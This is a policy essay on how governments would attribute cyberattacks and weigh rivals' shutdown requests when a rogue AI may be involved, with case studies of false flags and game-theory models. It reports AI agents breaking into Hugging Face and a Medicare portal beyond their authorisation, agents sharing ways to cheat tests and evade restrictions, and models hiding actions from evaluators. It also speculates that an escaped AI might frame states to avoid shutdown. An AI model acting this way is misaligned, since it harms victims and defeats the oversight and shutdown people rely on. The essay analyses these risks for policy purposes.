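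Anthropic inferred that the attack was automated partly from its speed, since Claude was carrying out several operations per second at the peak. A victim could have noticed that speed too, but would not have seen anyone approve the attack, so it might have concluded that an AI was acting alone. Anthropic knew people were involved because the attackers were using its service, which gave it records of their activity. If they had run a model on their own computers, no outside company would have had those records.

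Anthropic published no evidence for the link to China. Its report contains no network addresses, file fingerprints or details of the accounts. The attackers also relied mostly on publicly available hacking tools, which would have made it hard to identify them by their software. Anthropic may have had good evidence that it kept private, but outsiders could not check its conclusion.

The Chinese spokesperson Lin Jian, asked about the report on 14 November, said he was not familiar with the details and called such accusations groundless and lacking evidence (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). He would probably have said much the same if the accusation were true, but he was right that the public had seen no proof of Beijing's involvement.

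### How long OpenAI took to recognise its own agents

By contrast, nobody ordered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. On 8 July, AI agents in the test reached the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July.

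According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to strange activity inside its own network, but its staff saw no connection with Hugging Face.

OpenAI's investigators found the connection on 20 July, when they discovered passwords and keys for Hugging Face in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after a break-in on its own systems. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had held part of the evidence, and within a day of comparing it they realised they were dealing with a single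 incident.

Both companies are American and had strong reasons to talk. A laboratory in California and a data centre in Guizhou would make the same comparison through their governments, and each government would wonder what the other would learn from it.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, and on 27 June the staff on call decided that a suspicious test could continue. The company also reported that it had shut down all work with the model family involved by 23 July, but it found another version on 29 July. If a laboratory can overlook a model on its own machines for days, its first list of rented machines abroad will probably be incomplete.

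Australia waited much longer. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, early on 19 June Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, using an address meant for tips from the public.

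Nobody at the agency looked at the email for almost 36 hours. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's discovery | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI's discovery to telling the victim | Same day | At least 29 days |
| Break-in to telling the victim | 9 days | 83 days |

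If Washington had needed to know within 12 hours whether an American model was responsible, it would have missed the deadline in both the nine-day case and the 83-day case. A model running on rented machines could take longer to identify, because its developer would not have records of what it did there.

OpenAI could have avoided part of the delay in reporting the Medicare breach. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect it (Jose and Thomas,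 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review old runs, so faster notification would not have helped with detection. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

Defenders do not always need to know who is behind an attack before they act, as the players in the RAND exercises recognised. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that the attack on Hugging Face had already been contained when OpenAI noticed its own involvement. A government would still need to know who was responsible to decide whether to retaliate and whether to trust the state asking for help.

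### When Beijing accepted that the agents did it

China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, has accepted one account of American AI agents acting on their own. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents took over a German programmers' website and used it as a message board, posting more than 10,000 messages. In an article of 17 September, summarised in Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*, the ministry described how the agents shared ways to cheat on tests and get around restrictions. It blamed the agents and the slow disclosure, and did not call the episode an American operation.

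This is encouraging, because the ministry often accuses Washington of hacking. But the website was German, the incident was over, and the story supported China's argument that American companies are careless with AI. The ministry might have been more suspicious if the agents had entered a Chinese power company.

Americans might be no more trusting. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and predicted that this would have caused an international crisis. He made the point in passing and offered no evidence, but the reactions to GTG-1002 and to the older hacking disputes make his prediction plausible.

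### Volt Typhoon

The most serious of those disputes concerns Volt Typhoon, the name Microsoft gave in 2023 to a group that had hacked into American infrastructure. In February 2024 American agencies said the group worked for the Chinese state and had been in some networks for at least five years. Its targets included water utilities and transport hubs, according to Cyber Daily's *China admits to being behind Volt Typhoon cyber activity* (2025). The hackers didn't disrupt anything, but American officials concluded that they were preparing to do so in a future conflict.

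The hackers mostly used programs already installed on the machines they entered, so they left little distinctive software behind. The American case relied heavily on the hackers' behaviour. A water utility holds few secrets, so spies have little reason to stay in its systems for years, but someone planning sabotage does.

China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center disputed American claims that Beijing was behind Volt Typhoon in three reports, published in April, July and October 2024. In the first, it said that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group, and that American agencies and companies had blamed Beijing to get more money from Congress. By October it was accusing American agencies of disguising their own attacks as the work of other countries. The same break-ins had by then been blamed on a criminal group, a Chinese operation and an American deception.

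Chinese officials gave a different impression in private. At a half-day meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the Foreign Ministry, linked the attacks to American military support for Taiwan, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*. He did not say directly that China was responsible. The Journal, as quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, called his remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation took them as an admission.

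The account comes from unnamed American officials, and Beijing has not confirmed it. If they understood Wang correctly, a Chinese official can acknowledge privately what the government denies in public. That might help in an AI emergency, when officials could admit more in private. But Wang's remark would have served Beijing as a warning about Taiwan, while admitting that a Chinese model had escaped would bring no such benefit.

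### Accusations in both directions

China has increasingly copied the American practice of publishing detailed accusations. The US Justice Department has charged named Chinese hackers since 2014, including 12 in March 2025. In April 2025 police in Harbin put three people on a wanted list, saying they had worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA) and attacked computer systems for the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted that February.

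In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center, which generates the country's standard time. The ministry said the NSA first got into staff members' phones and later into the centre's network. Disrupting such a centre could affect communications, finance and power, so the charge resembled Washington's complaint about Volt Typhoon. No independent investigator is known to have confirmed this accusation or the one about the games.

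The exchanges continued in 2026. In July Lin rejected reports from the United States and Paraguay of a China-linked intrusion into Paraguayan government systems. On 26 August the US Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized domains used by two hacking platforms. They said a Chinese state-sponsored group called QTFY had created the platforms. Lin replied the next day that the statement lacked evidence. He also complained that Washington had never responded to the accusation about the time centre, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026).

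Seizing the domains was a better way to present evidence than a press statement alone, because American officials had to persuade a court first. But the court was American, and Beijing had no part in the case.

Russian officials also tend to deny the charge and point to a lack of proof. In February 2018, the US and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, a destructive program that had spread around the world. The Kremlin spokesperson Dmitry Peskov called the accusation groundless and part of a Russophobic campaign. Russian officials often offer to talk as well, as Zakharova did in April 2026.

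Both governments issue denials so regularly that the denials have become less useful. If Beijing truthfully said that an escaped model had carried out an attack without orders from any Chinese official, Washington would hear much the same reply it received about GTG-1002 and QTFY. American officials have a similar problem, because their silence about the time centre gives Beijing no way to tell an operation they will not discuss from one that never happened.

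### Could a neutral body decide?

In 2017 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called for an independent organisation that would investigate state cyberattacks and publish its evidence, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. That year Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, in the RAND report *Stateless Attribution*, proposed a consortium of technical experts and scholars. They excluded governments from it in the hope of making its findings more credible.

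No neutral body has the authority to investigate attacks between the three powers. The governments with the best intelligence do not want to share it with outsiders, and without it investigators often could not show who gave the orders. Governments also like to choose when to accuse a rival, and a neutral body could take away that choice or find against the government that had asked for its help. Its experts would probably come from security companies whose findings Beijing and Moscow already reject.

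Chemical weapons provide a partial precedent. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of an international investigation into who had used them in Syria. The next year the states in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted, over Russian opposition, to let the organisation identify the culprits. Its new team published its first findings in April 2020, about attacks in March 2017. A three-year delay would be far too long in an AI emergency. The vote shows that a majority of states can create an investigator that a major power opposes, but they need an existing treaty organisation to do so, and no equivalent exists for cyberattacks.

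A body that dealt only with AI incidents could ask the narrower question of whether the developer's records show that anyone ordered the attack, and could often answer it without intercepts or informants. OpenAI already allowed something similar when it asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its agents had behaved at Hugging Face, and hired CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. All three are American, OpenAI chose them, and Beijing publicly rejected CrowdStrike's claims about Chinese AI tools in October.

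Engineers from both countries could do such a review together, perhaps as part of the briefing on Hugging Face that the Center for American Progress proposes. They would need a way to detect missing or altered records, since a government hiding an attack could order a company to edit its records. An American developer would also have to show Chinese engineers how its model reasons and how the model got past its safeguards. The developer would be reluctant to do this, and the US government might forbid it.

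## Planted evidence and false flags

An investigator can read every trace correctly and still name the wrong culprit if the intruder planted evidence pointing to someone else, a tactic known as a false flag. Western governments have accused Russian intelligence of posing as North Korean hackers, ordinary criminals and the Islamic State. A government could also pose as a rogue AI, and a rogue AI could leave traces that look like a government's work.

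### What a forgery costs

Text is the easiest trace to forge, since anyone can leave a few Russian or Chinese words in a program. Time stamps are almost as easy, because a file's author can change the date inside it. Copying another group's code takes some study, but security companies publish descriptions of the malware they catch, and many attackers build on the same free tools.

Renting servers is also cheap. The attackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics controlled some of their victims' machines from a server in Argentina. In *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, the Russian security company Kaspersky traces the server to a Bulgarian reseller, whose customer had connected from Norway through a service that hides a user's real address. A related web domain listed a Swedish address and phone number, and its contact email led to a network in Kazakhstan. These leads pointed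 to five countries, but none revealed where the attackers were.

Long-term behaviour is much harder to fake. If a group has spied on the same ministries for eight years, rival intelligence services have a record of its habits, and a forger would have to make the new attack consistent with that record. Servers that a known group has used for years are also hard to use as false evidence, because the forger has to break into them first.

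Intercepted communications are probably the hardest evidence to fake, because the forger must guess which conversations the other side can hear and then stage false ones. The Allies did this with fake radio traffic before the Normandy landings in 1944, but it took months.

Most of the evidence that Washington could share with Beijing about a rogue AI would be traces that are easy to fake. Even if Chinese officials thought the Americans were honest, they would have a sound technical reason to doubt such evidence, because someone else might have faked it to deceive Washington.

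### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a cyberattack knocked out Wi-Fi and the Olympic website, and many spectators could not print their tickets. It also disabled ski lifts at a nearby resort. The program, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, stole passwords, copied itself to other computers and wiped files.

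Researchers soon found signs of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Talos, the research arm of the American technology company Cisco, reported that the program looked for a file whose name resembled those in an earlier Lazarus attack on a bank in Bangladesh. The program also wiped only the beginning of large files, as a Lazarus program had done. Talos considered the wiping method the better clue, but descriptions of both the file names and the method were public, so anyone could have copied them.

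Other clues pointed to China. The Israeli company Intezer found that the program shared 18.5 percent of its code with a tool used by APT3, a Chinese group. This overlap was weak evidence because the APT3 tool was itself based on Mimikatz, a password-stealing program that anyone can download. Intezer also found a function that it had seen only in the malware of another Chinese group, APT10. Talos also saw resemblances to NotPetya, and those pointed to Russia.

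The best evidence against North Korea was a hidden record called the Rich header. Microsoft's standard programming tools insert it automatically when someone builds a Windows program. It lists which versions of the tools the programmer used and how many pieces each one contributed. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component exactly matched the one in a known Lazarus program and matched no other file in Kaspersky's collection.

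Kaspersky found the match on 13 February but held back, because it "seemed too good to be true". Lazarus usually protected parts of its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, but the password in Olympic Destroyer was "123". North Korea also had little reason to sabotage a ceremony that Kim Jong Un's sister was attending.

The analysts then checked the header against the program itself. In a separate technical account, Kaspersky explains that the header listed the tools of Visual Studio 6, an old Microsoft product. But the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces, and it referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. A nearly identical program built with the 2010 version had a completely different header. The attackers must have copied the header from Lazarus.

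The attackers also seem to have mistakenly left a genuine header in another copy of the wiping component. This copy no longer waited an hour before shutting computers down, and its time stamp put it less than two hours after the attack on the ski hotels, so Kaspersky guessed that the attackers had been in a hurry and forgotten to forge the header. The time stamp could be false, but someone in France uploaded the file to a public scanning service three hours later. The attackers could not have backdated that service's records, and outside records in general are harder to forge than those in an attacker's own file.

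Kaspersky had shown that the North Korean clue was fake, but not who had planted it. It noticed habits it had seen before in Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, and wondered whether someone was framing Sofacy too. About two weeks after the attack, anonymous American officials blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and said its hackers had used North Korean internet addresses, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* (2018). Kaspersky dismissed such claims as unverifiable rumour. It is a Russian company, but the objection was fair, since the officials had published no evidence.

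In October 2020, the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced charges against members of the agency's Unit 74455, including two men accused of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer. The indictment alleges conduct that no one could have discovered from the malware alone. It says that the officers studied Lazarus malware for months in order to imitate it, and that shortly after releasing their own program, they logged into a server in Moscow to look for news of the attack.

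The British government supported the accusation the same day. In *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), it said the GRU had tried to pass as both North Korean and Chinese hackers. No court has tested the American case, and the officers are unlikely to travel to a country that would extradite them.

### A jihadist banner

The attackers of the French broadcaster TV5Monde used a much simpler disguise. On 8 April 2015 they cut the transmission of 11 channels, took over the network's website and posted "Je Suis IS" there under the name "Cybercaliphate", according to *Islamic State hacks French TV station's broadcasts, websites* (2015). The slogan mocked "Je Suis Charlie", which mourners had adopted after gunmen killed staff of the magazine Charlie Hebdo that January, so the French public was ready to believe that the attackers supported Islamic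 State.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde* says the disguise misled the French authorities at first. But France's cybersecurity agency sent a team to the station the morning after the attack, and the technical traces it later shared showed malware belonging to APT28, also known as Sofacy. In June a judicial source told the news agency AFP that investigators were now looking at that group, SecurityWeek reported.

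Even then, the traces were not conclusive. According to Packet Storm, the security company Trend Micro examined them and thought two unrelated intruders had most likely been inside the network. France formally blamed the GRU in its Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025).

### Genuine tools in the wrong hands

Turla, a group that France has since tied to Russia's FSB, broke into the systems of Iranian hackers and used what it found there, so it did not need to forge anything. In late 2017 and early 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that Turla was using two spying tools, Neuron and Nautilus. A joint advisory from the NCSC and the NSA (2019) concluded that both tools were very likely Iranian, and that the Iranians almost certainly did not know Turla had them.

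Turla stole the Iranian hackers' files, lists of their victims and recordings of what they typed. It also used an Iranian control server to deliver its own malware. A ministry that traced such an intrusion would have found a real Iranian tool or server, and could reasonably have blamed Iran.

Connection records exposed Turla. On some victims' machines, an address linked to the Iranians had installed a tool, and computers linked to Turla had later connected to it. Investigators also recovered a log showing that Turla had scanned more than 3,500 addresses for Iranian back doors. This suggests Turla was not working with the Iranians, since a partner would presumably have known where the back doors were.

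The advisory describes Turla's purpose as collecting intelligence and does not claim that it wanted to frame Iran, so this may not have been a false flag. But the case weakens the rule that control of infrastructure is hard to fake, because a capable intelligence service needs only one successful break-in to do it.

### Will the truth arrive in time?

Many specialists think false flags seldom work for long. Risky Business' *Srsly Risky Biz*, a security newsletter, called the Olympic forgery a little sloppy and said it held up for only a few days. John Demers, the American official who announced the charges, said in *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers* that both NotPetya's disguise and the attempt to blame North Korea had failed.

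Well-equipped intelligence services have good reason to be confident about who carried out an attack, because they can watch the attackers directly. An American intelligence report from February 2018 said that the GRU had access to as many as 300 Olympic computers early that month. An analyst who knew this would have given little weight to a file header that pointed to Lazarus.

An older case also supports the optimists. Before the 1984 Los Angeles Olympics, Soviet intelligence circulated fake Ku Klux Klan leaflets that threatened African athletes. Thomas Rid, a scholar of intelligence history, told reporters that the US government exposed the forgery very quickly and no African athletes withdrew. The athletes learned of the forgery before they had to decide whether to compete.

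But these are all cases that somebody discovered. A successful false flag would be recorded as an ordinary attack by the wrong country, so nobody can use the known cases to estimate how many false flags there are or how often they fail. Some failures are also missing, because agencies may keep quiet about deceptions they saw through to protect their sources. The main culprits in these cases are Russian, which may reflect Russia's habits or where Western investigators look. Kaspersky had earlier reported that Lazarus itself planted signs of a Russian origin in attacks on banks.

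Even the exposed cases lasted long enough to matter in an emergency:

| Case | First public doubt or correction | Formal government account |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic Destroyer | 5 days | 32 months |
| TV5Monde | 2 months | 10 years |
| Turla's Iranian tools | About 18 months | About 2 years |

The times for Turla start at the first British warning because the public does not know when Turla stole the tools. The five-day figure is generous because it refers to Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), which said only that the mixture of borrowed code might indicate a false flag. Intelligence services may have known the truth sooner in all three cases, but a rival government would have had to take their word for it.

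The optimists are probably right about decisions that take weeks, such as whether to impose sanctions or go to war over an attack that has ended. But in the hypothetical case, Beijing and Moscow have a few hours to decide whether to disconnect the listed data centres, so a forgery would work if it went undetected until the next morning.

A forger may not need to convince anyone. Talos warned that a government could deny an attack by citing outside researchers who were misled by planted clues. If three respectable companies blame three different countries, a state that does not want to help can say it is waiting for the experts to agree.

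### Blaming a rogue AI

There is no public record of a government blaming a rogue AI for an attack the government itself carried out, so any account of how this might happen is conjecture. But people have already directed an attack in which an AI did most of the work, in the GTG-1002 campaign. Agents have also attacked without orders, in the Hugging Face break-in, so a government that falsely claimed its model had acted by itself would be describing a kind of event that has happened before.

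NotPetya, which disguised sabotage as crime, is the closest precedent for a state disguising its attack as the work of a rogue AI. In June 2017 it showed victims a ransom note demanding $300 in bitcoin, but according to the American indictment, the attackers could not have restored the files of anyone who paid. If a state falsely blames North Korea, Pyongyang has a reason to protest and offer evidence, but a fictitious gang or a rogue AI has no government to speak for it. The attacking government could even present itself as another victim and ask for help.

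A government that blamed a laboratory on its own soil would be admitting that the laboratory had lost a dangerous model, and other governments would ask to see the records. A forger would then have to invent weeks of instructions, model reasoning and payments that matched the records of cloud companies and network operators abroad. The more records there are, the more likely two of them are to conflict, as the Rich header conflicted with the program. Blaming an unknown person who had downloaded a free model would avoid most of these checks, but that claim would be harder to believe without evidence.

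More troublingly, a state could take over an intrusion that a real rogue AI began, much as Turla took over Iranian ones. The laboratory would truthfully confirm that its model had escaped, and the victim would find genuine traces of the model, but the state would be responsible for the later activity. Investigators who had already confirmed the escape might see no reason to look for anyone else.

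### When the AI leaves the misleading traces

A rogue AI could also set governments against each other by accident, through the ordinary reuse of code and servers. Suppose a copy running in Guizhou attacked a Russian power company. Russian investigators would first see a Chinese address. If the AI had used free tools that also appear in Chinese operations, comparing the code would seem to confirm the suspicion, as it briefly did with Olympic Destroyer.

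Deliberate framing is more speculative. Models have hidden their actions from evaluators, according to industry reports cited by China's standards committee, but no AI system is known to have planted evidence against a state. An AI trying to keep running would have a reason to do so, since governments that suspect each other are less likely to agree to disconnect it together. It might also check its forgeries more carefully than the hurried attackers of 2018 did.

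A rogue AI would still struggle to produce the traces that are hardest to fake. If it had been loose for only a week, it could not easily supply years of consistent behaviour, or know what each intelligence service had overheard. If American agencies had been listening to the Chinese unit that the evidence implicated and had heard nothing about an attack, they would have some reason to doubt the evidence, but they would also have to consider that they had missed the order.

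## How a government would weigh a rival's request

Beijing would probably have to answer Washington's request before anyone knew for certain who or what was behind the activity. A short calculation can show how sure Beijing would need to be before complying.

### How sure is sure enough?

Let *p* be the probability that the request is genuine. Complying with a genuine request spares the recipient harm *B*, while complying with a ruse causes it harm *C*. Disconnecting the machines causes a further loss *D* in either case. Refusal has a value of zero, because *B* already includes the damage that refusing a genuine request would allow.

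Complying with a genuine request is then worth *B* − *D*, and complying with a ruse is worth −*C* − *D*. Weighting each result by its probability gives an expected value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *D*. Complying is better than refusing when this value is above zero, which means when

*p* > (*C* + *D*) / (*B* + *C*)

The numbers below are invented and have no unit. Only their relative size matters.

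| Invented request | *B* | *C* | *D* | Comply if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the listed data centres in calm times | 100 | 50 | 10 | 0.40 |
| The same request during a military crisis | 100 | 300 | 10 | 0.775 |
| Disconnect one data centre for an hour | 40 | 5 | 2 | About 0.16 |

In the second case the rogue AI is no more dangerous than in the first, but a trick would do six times as much harm, so the recipient needs to be almost twice as sure that the request is genuine. Granting the third request would do less good if it were genuine. Beijing could still grant it while thinking it was probably a trick, because it could reconnect the machines quickly and would lose little if it were wrong. If disconnection would do more harm than the rogue AI, so that *D* is larger than *B*, even certainty that the request was genuine would not justify complying.

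Suppose Beijing initially gives the request a 0.20 chance of being genuine, or odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, multiplies those odds by how many times as likely the new evidence is if the request is genuine than if it is a ruse. Beijing needs evidence about 2.7 times as likely under a genuine request to reach 0.40, and about 13.8 times as likely to reach 0.775. It needs no further evidence for the one-hour disconnection.

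Three independent pieces of evidence, each 2.4 times as likely if the request is genuine as if it is not, would together be enough in the military crisis. But three American reports based on the same American logs are not independent, and anyone who could forge one could probably forge the others. A long technical file would hardly change the odds if a forger could also have produced it.

Beijing could also do the calculation separately for each data centre on the list, which would partly protect it if Washington had added a few unrelated targets to a genuine request.

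Shortly before the September 2026 talks, China Central Television raised the same problem when it called for distinguishing "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", according to the Center for American Progress. The Center proposed that the two governments start by agreeing on a narrow definition of a genuine threat. A definition would save time in an emergency, but it would do little to raise *p*, because a government planning a disguised attack would write its request to meet the definition.

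### Why Beijing would start with a low estimate

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of this kind of suspicion, the security dilemma, in 1978. A state that arms itself for protection can make its neighbours less safe, and they arm in response even if nobody wants a war. The problem is worst when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike, according to the summary in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025).

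An honest American response to a rogue AI could look like preparation for an attack on China, because Washington might take much the same steps in both cases. It might raise the alert level of its forces in case someone exploited the emergency, put its cyber units on a war footing and take its most valuable computers off the network. If it then asked Beijing to disconnect data centres, Chinese officers would see the request alongside those steps.

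Ben Buchanan, who later worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, extended the argument to computer networks in his book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. States break into rivals' networks partly for defence, to learn what attacks those rivals are preparing. They have to get in early, because finding a way into a well-protected network can take months. But an intruder can often use the same access to spy or to do damage. A government that finds an intruder in its systems cannot easily tell which was intended, so it tends to assume the intruder meant to do damage.

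Even if a request is honest, a very accurate list of data centres might therefore do less to convince China than American officials expect. If Washington correctly names 12 machines in Guizhou, the accuracy suggests that the copies of the AI are real. It also suggests that American agencies may already be inside Chinese networks, where they could have placed the copies themselves. The list is likely to be accurate whether the request is honest or a disguised attack.

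### Two games that look alike

Beijing might believe the warning and still doubt that other governments will disconnect their own machines. Game theorists use two simple stories for situations like this.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts his partner will go after the hare, so each needs reassurance about the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Reassurance doesn't help there, because a player who is sure the other will cooperate gains most by betraying them.

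Abraham and colleagues show how one contest can become either game. They model two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for people in most or all important mental work. Each country chooses a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. Going faster improves a country's chance of finishing first, but if either country does so, both face the added danger.

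Suppose, using invented numbers, that finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second 40. A country that speeds up alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth an extra 12. If the shared danger subtracts 5 from that gain, each country speeds up whatever its rival does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger subtracts 20, neither wants to speed up alone, but each will speed up if it expects the other to. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the structure of a stag hunt.

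An official who would cooperate if a rival did can sound the same as one who would compete regardless. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", as the Center for American Progress reported. He could have meant that the United States would pause if China did, or he could have been justifying a race he wanted to win whether or not China paused.

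Joint disconnection is a stag hunt if every government fears the rogue AI more than it values a few days' advantage over its rivals. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma if one of them would rather keep training new models in its own data centres while the others switch theirs off. The copies in Guizhou would presumably worry Beijing, but a copy attacking only American banks might not worry it much.

The formula can partly account for this. Suppose the disconnection works only if the Americans and Russians also do their part, and Beijing thinks there is an even chance that they will. The expected benefit of complying with a genuine request then falls from 100 to 50, and the first threshold in the table rises from 0.40 to 0.60. To lower it again, Beijing would need evidence about what was happening in American and Russian data centres, not better evidence about the rogue AI.

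Abraham and colleagues also examine repeated decisions. Countries can sustain restraint if each expects the contest to continue and can punish cheating later, but in this model AGI arrives only once and ends the game. A government that thought its rival was a month from a decisive lead would have little reason to protect its reputation for keeping promises. Punishment also requires detecting cheating, which is why Abraham and colleagues consider verification so important.

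Their model assumes that both countries have the same information and see the same risks, and they acknowledge that differing information could change the results. A disguised request depends on such a difference, because the sender knows whether it is lying and the recipient does not. The race model therefore helps explain what each side wants, but is less helpful for judging whether a rival's request is honest.

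RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives a gloomier result. The United States and China can sabotage each other's AI programmes as well as compete. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in a single round both countries choose sabotage. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, unlike in the other model. The two papers disagree and make different assumptions about what each country gains, which is a reason not to put much weight on either as a prediction.

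### When a shutdown request resembles sabotage

Some American writers recommend that states threaten sabotage. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They expected states to threaten rival projects that came close to superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task. Each state would hold back because it knew others could disrupt its work, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres.

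A state might threaten sabotage because it fears that a rival will use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or that the rival will lose control of it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise finds that states could be motivated to sabotage a rival either by its success or by its misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend. It adds that a regime based on this threat may come about by default, and cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent.

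An official in Beijing who knew this argument would notice that Washington's request closely resembled it. A state practising MAIM wants to stop work in certain Chinese data centres, and it may justify this by the danger of an AI that nobody controls. Washington's request would have the same effect and offer the same justification. If Beijing complied, Washington would not have to risk an intrusion or a missile strike.

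Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) made the resemblance closer when they answered critics of their proposal. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that the threat of sabotage works whether or not anyone can attribute the sabotage. It also favours some deliberate ambiguity about which activities would provoke sabotage, and an escalation ladder that starts with milder measures. Chinese officials could reasonably see an unexplained fault in a data centre, followed by an American request to switch the centre off, as two steps on that ladder.

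In the formula, this lowers Beijing's initial *p* because it gives Washington a motive to lie. It also raises *C*, because a ruse might make China lose its place in a race that some strategists consider decisive. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, great powers facing such a loss have sometimes started preventive wars. A government with that fear would expect a trick to do far more harm than the loss of a night's computing.

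The doctrine could also discourage honest senders. If losing control of a model is grounds for sabotage, an American government that reported an escape would be giving China and Russia a reason to attack the laboratory the model escaped from. The government might wait until it was sure it could not contain the model alone, and by then the copies would have spread further.

A threat of force could make the recipient more willing to cooperate. Suppose Beijing expects Washington to attack the data centres itself if a genuine request fails, and that China would lose another 50 as a result. Refusing now carries an expected loss, so the first threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.30. But the threat would also make the request look more like coercion, which would probably lower *p*, and Washington could easily lose more than it gained.

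Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most complaints about MAIM are really about the race to superintelligence, which would make states fear and sabotage one another even without MAIM. They have a point, because the Chinese officials in Geneva were suspicious of American motives in 2024, before anyone had proposed the doctrine. They also want states to agree on ways to verify what happens in each other's data centres, including inspections. If inspections were already in place when the rogue AI escaped, Beijing could check much of Washington's story.

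But governments would need to build that system first, and the threat might make them hide more. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique of the proposal, argues that it understates how hard it would be for rivals to observe each other's progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if laboratories became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the whole arrangement would depend on the threat of missiles. A government under such a threat would be reluctant to tell a rival where its data centres are and what condition they are in, even to help stop a rogue AI.

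MAIM is a proposal by private citizens, and its publication does not show that American agencies plan to follow it. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts understand the strategic importance of AI as well as Americans do. If that is true, Beijing will have considered the possibility of sabotage whether or not Washington adopts the doctrine.

### What players did in the exercises

Exercises are the closest thing to evidence of how officials would make this choice. Smith and colleagues count 50 places for players in the RAND games on a "robot insurgency", which ran over two months from spring 2025. Current or former American officials filled 17 of them, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. One session had only officials, while another had 11 analysts and one official.

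In the first half, when nobody knew who had attacked Los Angeles, players in all four sessions worried that more attacks might follow. They said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. The formula treats refusal as zero, with the recipient carrying on as before. But these players would have been preparing for a confrontation while they waited, and a rival that had sent an honest request would have seen this.

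In the second half, once players knew that AI agents were responsible, those in every session wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before the crisis. The organisers had, in effect, raised *p* to 1. The result supports the claim that American officials would want China's help if they were certain about the cause, but it doesn't show what they would do if *p* were 0.40 or 0.775.

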